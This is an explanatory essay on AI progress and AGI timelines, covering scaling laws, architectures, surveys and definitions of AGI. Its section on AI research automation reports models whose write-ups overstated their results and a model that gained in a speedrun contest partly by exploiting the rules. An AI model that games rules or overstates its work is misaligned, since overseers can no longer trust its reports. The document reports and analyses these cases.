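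The shape of the transformer mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But with an exponent of 0.05, making up a 3 percent difference in loss takes about 80 percent more computation.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. They included several variants of the transformer, networks based on convolution (which combines each position with its neighbours), and MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions without convolution or attention. The best design changed with scale, but the ordinary transformer scaled best overall. Performer, an early form of linear attention, scaled poorly. A low loss in pretraining didn't guarantee that a design would do well after further training on language tasks.

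*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each improvement in AI methods contributed to progress. According to an earlier estimate, better methods reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models and could explain a factor of less than 10. From the published literature, they estimated that improvements they didn't test added another factor of less than 10, for a combined factor below 100.

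They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found that the transformer had a better exponent, while many other improvements hardly changed it. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the improvements together came to a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The switch seems to have outweighed the other improvements only for developers with a great deal of computation. This result relies on extending curves from small experiments far beyond the range tested.

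A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the study removed only six improvements. It lists many others that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including fine-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention and a new training algorithm called Muon, which are used in open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Most of these came after 2023, so the objection does little to weaken the historical account, but it is a good reason not to assume that progress since then has followed the same pattern.

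### State-space models and hybrids

The most successful rivals to attention are state-space models, which return to a state of fixed size but avoid the slow training of older recurrent networks. In the simplest case, with one number as the state, the model computes

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step *t*, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. Suppose the state is 4 after the model reads a policy number, and three irrelevant words follow. If *a* is always 0.5, the state fades to 0.5. Mamba, a design from 2023, instead computes *a*, *b* and *c* from the current token, so it can set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 on irrelevant words and keep the 4. Because each step only multiplies and adds, hardware can combine the steps in parallel during training. That parallelism has the cost Merrill and Sabharwal expected: in one pass, models like Mamba face the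 same theoretical limit on tracking shuffled cups as transformers do.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse when they had to copy from the context or learn from examples in it, for instance when looking up a number in a long phone book. Attention keeps every entry available, while a state-space model has a fixed-size state that can't hold them all, so it has to discard some information before it reaches the question.

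A hybrid state-space model in which only 7 percent of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The researchers predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer. A few attention layers were apparently enough to provide most of what the pure state-space models lacked.

Several developers of open models have since adopted hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, and the Korean model Solar Open 2 use linear attention in three layers out of four. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear beat full attention under the same training, with an advantage equivalent to about 16 percent more computation, which is a small constant-factor gain. The main benefit comes when running the model, which needs up to 75 percent less memory to store its context.

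MiniMax, another Chinese company, instead returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025, after using linear attention in seven of every eight layers. In small tests, its hybrids had scored as well as full-attention models on standard benchmarks, but larger hybrids were weaker at reasoning that links several facts. This fits Tay's finding that small comparisons can favour the wrong design.

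So attention in every layer isn't essential, and several designs could probably have supported today's systems. But the open hybrids still keep some attention and use much the same pretraining and reinforcement learning as transformers, so they are weak evidence that a radically different design would do as well. Such designs are rarely tested at scale. Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the start-up Pathway, considers transformers ill-suited to learning from experience, but the model Pathway discussed with Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* had only 150 million weights.

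### Where recent progress came from

OpenAI's published pretraining losses offer a way to examine how much of the recent progress scale can explain. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76, the loss of the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, would take around three years at the old rate and about half a year at the new one.

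A scaling law doesn't predict this, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. Either computation began to grow much faster, or the methods improved, or the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. As an outside comparison, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test set with the same tokenizer, a score close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

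OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives a more specific version, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity took effect at once. If that is right, the acceleration is partly catching up and may not continue. The published figures can't separate the contribution of research from that of computation.

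In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He led the 2020 study of scaling laws, but he now stresses how much pretraining loss leaves out. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

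| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Epoch AI's own index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was roughly a year and a half of normal progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

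Reinforcement learning also uses computation, so a gain without lower loss may still come from scale. But other evidence also points to better methods. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. METR spent eleven weeks studying confidential material at Anthropic. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was convinced that faster growth in training computation was not the reason.

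All this is hard to reconcile with the view that the methods of 2023 needed only more computation. It is much easier to reconcile with the view that no further idea as large as the transformer is needed, because reasoning training and better pretraining improve the existing approach. Computation also helps researchers find better methods, since they have to test their ideas in training runs, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But Amodei's hypothesis that clever techniques matter little compared with computation and data now looks too strong, even at his own company.

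### How soon a missing idea could arrive

Suppose the critics are right and a general learner does need another idea on that scale. Many people would infer that it must be far off. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common mathematical version, if *a* years have passed since the last comparable idea, the chance of another within *t* years is

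$$P(t)=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important idea is 50 percent within nine years and 25 percent within three. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, and the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of something as important within about five years. Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it in roughly the same time.

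The estimate depends on how basic the missing idea is. Neural networks date from around the 1950s, so it would take more than twenty years to reach a 25 percent chance of another idea that basic. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one, and most of the critics' proposals use them. But Lindy's Law estimates the chance that some important idea will appear, and that idea may not be the missing one. If the next big idea had only an even chance of solving the problem, the 25 percent would fall to 12.5 percent.

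Alexander also expects the next idea to spread faster than the last. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up the necessary computing power. A new design could use existing data centres. He thinks that if progress with transformers stopped, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had and then continue from where they left off.

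A few months seems optimistic, because the comparisons by Tay and colleagues and MiniMax's experience suggest that a company might need several large runs to find a good design. A design that learns continually from customers could also require new ways of testing and securing it. Still, these delays would probably last years rather than decades, so Alexander is right that needing a new idea doesn't by itself put a general learner in the distant future.

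Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he would bet that there is another architecture that would be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", and suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. That goes beyond the words Marcus quotes, because Altman could expect a much better architecture to exist without thinking that AGI requires it.

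### Whether AI could find it

If AI could search for new ideas, the intervals between past ones would be a poor guide to when the next will come. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested this kind of invention directly. Models had to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude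 Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. Because of that prior knowledge, their scores are more evidence about carrying out an idea than about inventing one.

This was a single task, and the method was a far smaller advance than the transformer. But other tests had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

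METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let six models continue from an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. People seem to have spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, including the cost of time spent on failed ideas, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

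A stronger model can do better. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with an image classifier, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no progress. Fable found a way of shrinking the images that cut the record training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. Some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade its work.

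None of these tests measured invention by GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and models of late 2026 have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But while a computer can check a proof with certainty and little compute, the only way to find out whether an architecture scales well is to train it at several sizes. An AI that tested thousands of designs on tiny models might discard the one that would improve fastest with scale. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

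The need for large runs also complicates forecasts in which AI improves its own methods much faster than companies can build computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company's 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods if the newer model uses three times the computation, but only 2.5 times if both use the 2025 amount. Past records therefore exaggerate how fast methods would improve if computation stayed fixed. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and computation doesn't grow much in between.

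AI can help people reach the new idea sooner without inventing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT.com, 2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

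METR's study of Anthropic likewise estimated that AI might be responsible for 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration, but found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. METR called the 80 percent estimate uncertain. The estimate is compatible with the poor results on invention if agents mostly help researchers test more of their own ideas. A researcher who once had time to test five unusual architectures in a year might now test fifty, if the company provides enough computing power.

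## How the choice of words changes expectations

Two people can agree on how much AI speeds up research and still give very different dates for AGI, because they mean different things by "AGI". Careful definitions don't fully solve the problem. When survey designers used two descriptions of what looks like a single event, AI researchers gave dates more than half a century apart.

### Tasks and occupations

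*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. In it, 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

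These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. A claims handler reads letters, phones garages and decides how much to pay. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, including coordinating the others, they could do the handler's whole job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

The gap first appeared in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It remained in the newest wave, which had 1,580 respondents, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Researchers answered that survey in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026.

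| Survey | 50 percent chance for every task | 50 percent chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in general. Some respondents may have thought of tasks as mental work but assumed that occupations included physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to ignore adoption. Only in the question about tasks were respondents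 told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Grace and colleagues calculated the dates by fitting a curve to each researcher's estimates and averaging the curves, so the dates also don't show what a typical researcher answered. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an event by 2050 at 70, 60, 55, 5 and 5 percent. Three of them think the event will probably happen by then, but the average is only 39 percent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 percent after 2050. A minority of firm sceptics can make the combined date decades later.

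Wording also had a large effect within the question about tasks. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely the event was by certain years, and the other half in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The first group's forecast reached 50 percent after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular date, but better evidence of a change in opinion, since the questions stayed much the same from 2022 to 2023 and both dates moved much closer.

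Wording can also change when other people report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as an effect of framing. But it describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than the survey's, so a reader who saw only this description would not find the gap odd.

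### What "scaling up current AI approaches" means

In a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics, 76 percent of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a report by AAAI (2025), an international association of AI researchers. The much-quoted 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI.

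The question was about scaling up, so someone who expected AGI within ten years from a transformer with a new way to keep learning could still have answered "very unlikely". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, left out this distinction. Landymore's headline, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, went further, although an approach that needs an addition isn't a dead end. Landymore also described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, which readers will probably take in the competence sense.

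The meaning of "current" has also changed. In early 2025, reasoning models were only a few months old. The term now covers long reinforcement learning runs and harnesses with searchable notes, which few respondents could have had in mind.

A smaller survey by the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 how and when AGI would arrive, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it first trained on. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. Yet 52 percent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 respondents must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists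 or will within five years.

### From a score to a date

The Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, shows how the same facts can lead to different forecasts. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched the professionals on 2.5 percent of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score at 41.3 percent, about twice GPT-6 Astra's.

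Someone who defines AGI by competence can choose a threshold and extend the trend. Scores with a maximum often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor *g* each month:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,g^{\,t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of projects done well at the start and $p_t$ is the share after *t* months. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in 13 months, or about 29 percent a month. At that rate, the best score would reach 50 percent in about six weeks, 90 percent in ten months and 99 percent in nineteen months, but it would never quite reach 100 percent. So a person who wants AI to do "most" of this work would expect that around the end of 2026, but the trend gives no date for "every" project.

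Two data points are too few for a serious forecast, and the index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet. But the calculation is typical of people who use the competence sense, who count tasks, look for a threshold and expect to notice it approaching.

The score is less useful to someone who thinks the models lack a way to keep learning. Each project starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, so a system that never learned anything on the job could in principle score 100 percent. The forecast depends instead on when someone will supply the missing part, and no benchmark measures the chance of that happening in a given year. If the chance is 10 percent each year, the odds that someone has supplied it reach 50 percent after between six and seven years. If the chance is 30 percent, they reach 50 percent after about two.

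This second person also expects a different pattern of change. Until the missing part exists, jobs that depend on long experience would change little. Once it exists, a system that can learn one such job in a few weeks can probably learn many others, and its makers can copy it. An insurer focused on competence would count how many more of its tasks the model can do each quarter, while one focused on learning would check whether the same model handles claims better in June than in January.

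How close AI seems depends on the test. In late 2026, the leading systems scored 100 percent on unfamiliar games, 41 percent on freelance projects, and 23 percent on series of linked assignments.

### Olympiad gold

In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Patel thought the problems were so hard that such a system should be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson answered that winning gold would be another benchmark like the rest.

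When the two spoke again in June 2026, Patel said this answer had turned out to be right. AI had improved in general, but there had been no "aha" moment when it reached gold. Sanderson explained that people can train for much of the Olympiad, including by learning brute-force methods for geometry. In 2024 AI solved the geometry problem in nineteen seconds but struggled with the more playful combinatorics problems. He thought it would have won gold that year if the exam had contained more geometry.

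Patel then asked whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Sanderson said it would depend on the solution. An AI that knows every field might find a link between two of them, which would be little evidence that it could do office work. If the solution required a new body of theory, the AI would need an ability that today's models seemed to lack, and it would be harder to guess what else it could do.

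Within months, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it "can't be my video editor".

### The contract clause and the "AGI era"

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI". OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the claim. The companies reportedly also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system capable of producing about $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a narrow system could qualify ahead of a brilliant learner if it was profitable enough and the learner earned little.

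In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, but a later revision ended that arrangement. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era".

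*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era at about the same time as Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Siegler points out that a company can use a vague term freely once no contract depends on it, which helps reconcile the two remarks. Siegler adds that the declaration was likely to make people expect the world to change overnight.

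Brockman was particularly impressed by Astra's ability to fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied that he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Both were judging competence, but Astra would fail Walsh's far stricter test if it couldn't do just one of those things, so both men could be right about what it can do.

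Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that nobody could judge the claim without a more stable definition. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI depends on what counts as economically valuable, which varies with wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. The question about tools matters for Astra because its score on unfamiliar games depended heavily on the harness.

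### Patel's change of mind

In mid-2025 Patel gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026 he was still pressing Amodei on why models couldn't learn on the job. Mowshowitz called him "remarkably obsessed with continual learning" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. By October, Patel thought that systems matching people in every cognitive domain were "a couple years away", according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026).

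A month later, Patel (2026) gave his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

These forecasts are about different milestones, but a looser definition can't explain the change. In 2025, Patel defined AGI as AI that could do 95 percent of office jobs, and an AI as good as the best expert in every field could presumably do that too. So he now expects a harder milestone at an earlier date. His remark about the video editor shows that he hasn't lowered his standard for ordinary work either. He still thinks that people who expect GPT-6 to automate all office work misunderstand what a job involves.

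Patel used to expect gradual progress towards learning on the job. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, and that research to supply the missing abilities. His main evidence is mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why. He also cites Sholto Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas already known.

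In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, but it took about three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had both underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

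The inference from mathematics to other fields is less secure. Cindy Wu objected that defining the right measure is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied with several measures, including pretraining loss and how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But Astra already learns ARC Prize's small games in fewer actions than most people, and Patel still can't use it as a video editor. An AI may therefore do well on a measure that seems to capture general ability and still lack that ability, as with Olympiad medals. Models have also done poorly so far in direct tests of whether they can invent training methods, though none of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

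Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI could speed up its own development but doubts the effect will be as large as Patel expects. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's estimate at about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Such an explosion would require better AI to keep finding large improvements with roughly fixed computing power and real data, and Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a related objection from economists, that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last.

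Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after Patel's. Part of this difference comes from their different milestones, since full automation may include physical work that an expert in every academic field couldn't do without a robot. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in the debate, thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be better than any expert before 2029, while Erdil put it at 20 percent.

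Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. A good record of predicting benchmarks may therefore not show which group is right about when human-level AI will arrive, because the two could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what would follow from them.

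### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is close to general intelligence often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. A doubter says that only a machine with real intelligence could pass some test, then chooses a harder test when a machine passes it. Patel's question about the Olympiad could be an example, since a gold medal was once supposed to be enough to show real intelligence but later was no longer accepted as enough.

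The defence is that the medal was only a proxy. People who win gold at the Olympiad can usually learn many other things, so the medal is good evidence of general ability in a person. It is good evidence in a machine only if machines without general ability rarely win. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not general})}$$

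Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that a model is general, and expect a general model to win a gold medal 90 percent of the time and a narrow one 10 percent of the time. A medal would raise our estimate to 50 percent. If we then learn that narrow models win 80 percent of the time after enough practice, the same medal raises our estimate only from 10 to 11 percent. It would be a mistake to keep giving the medal as much weight as before.

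This defence works only if the ability being tested for stays the same. Patel's version does fairly well by that standard, because he has kept asking whether a model can learn and do an ordinary job. Someone who said that Olympiad gold required real intelligence, without saying what else such intelligence should make possible, has a weaker case for replacing the test. Doubters also have to learn from their wrong predictions. If machines keep passing tests years earlier than doubters expected, they will probably pass the next one early too, even if none of the tests measured generality.

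The goal can also become easier. This happens if a company first sets a standard for AGI as demanding as the one in OpenAI's charter and later calls a model AGI because it uses a computer well. Expectations about time have shifted too. Mowshowitz pointed out, in discussing the interview with Amodei, that people now treat ten years to human-level AI as a long time.

### Whether to drop the term

Several researchers have proposed giving up the term AGI. In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors urged the field to stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal" and to name more specific goals, because the word creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about what is worth building. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the same year that AGI is not a milestone, because no single advance in capability would transform the economy at once. Businesses need years to find uses for a technology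 and reorganize around it.

Some forecasters already use narrower terms. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes this from AI that can do all digital tasks, and thinks the first is somewhat less likely than not in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives an even chance that it will be under ten years. Separating the two estimates answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because it helps keep readers from mistaking a forecast about ability for one about the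 economy.

The milestones in these forecasts are all things that people might call AGI or something close to it:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Even chance by 2034 |
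| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2098 |

More specific terms would prevent many misunderstandings, but the last two rows show their limits. Grace and colleagues avoided the term "AGI" and wrote out both definitions, but still got a gap of decades between two milestones that should nearly coincide. New terms can also become vague as they spread, as "AGI" did.

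A broad term is also useful, because a list of specific milestones includes only the abilities someone thought to list, while a general learner would be important largely because it could take on work nobody had planned for. A system's score on a hundred previous jobs doesn't fully show whether it can learn the next one. People who use "AGI" to describe this ability can avoid much of the confusion by saying which jobs count, how well the system must do them, and whether it has to learn them after its release.
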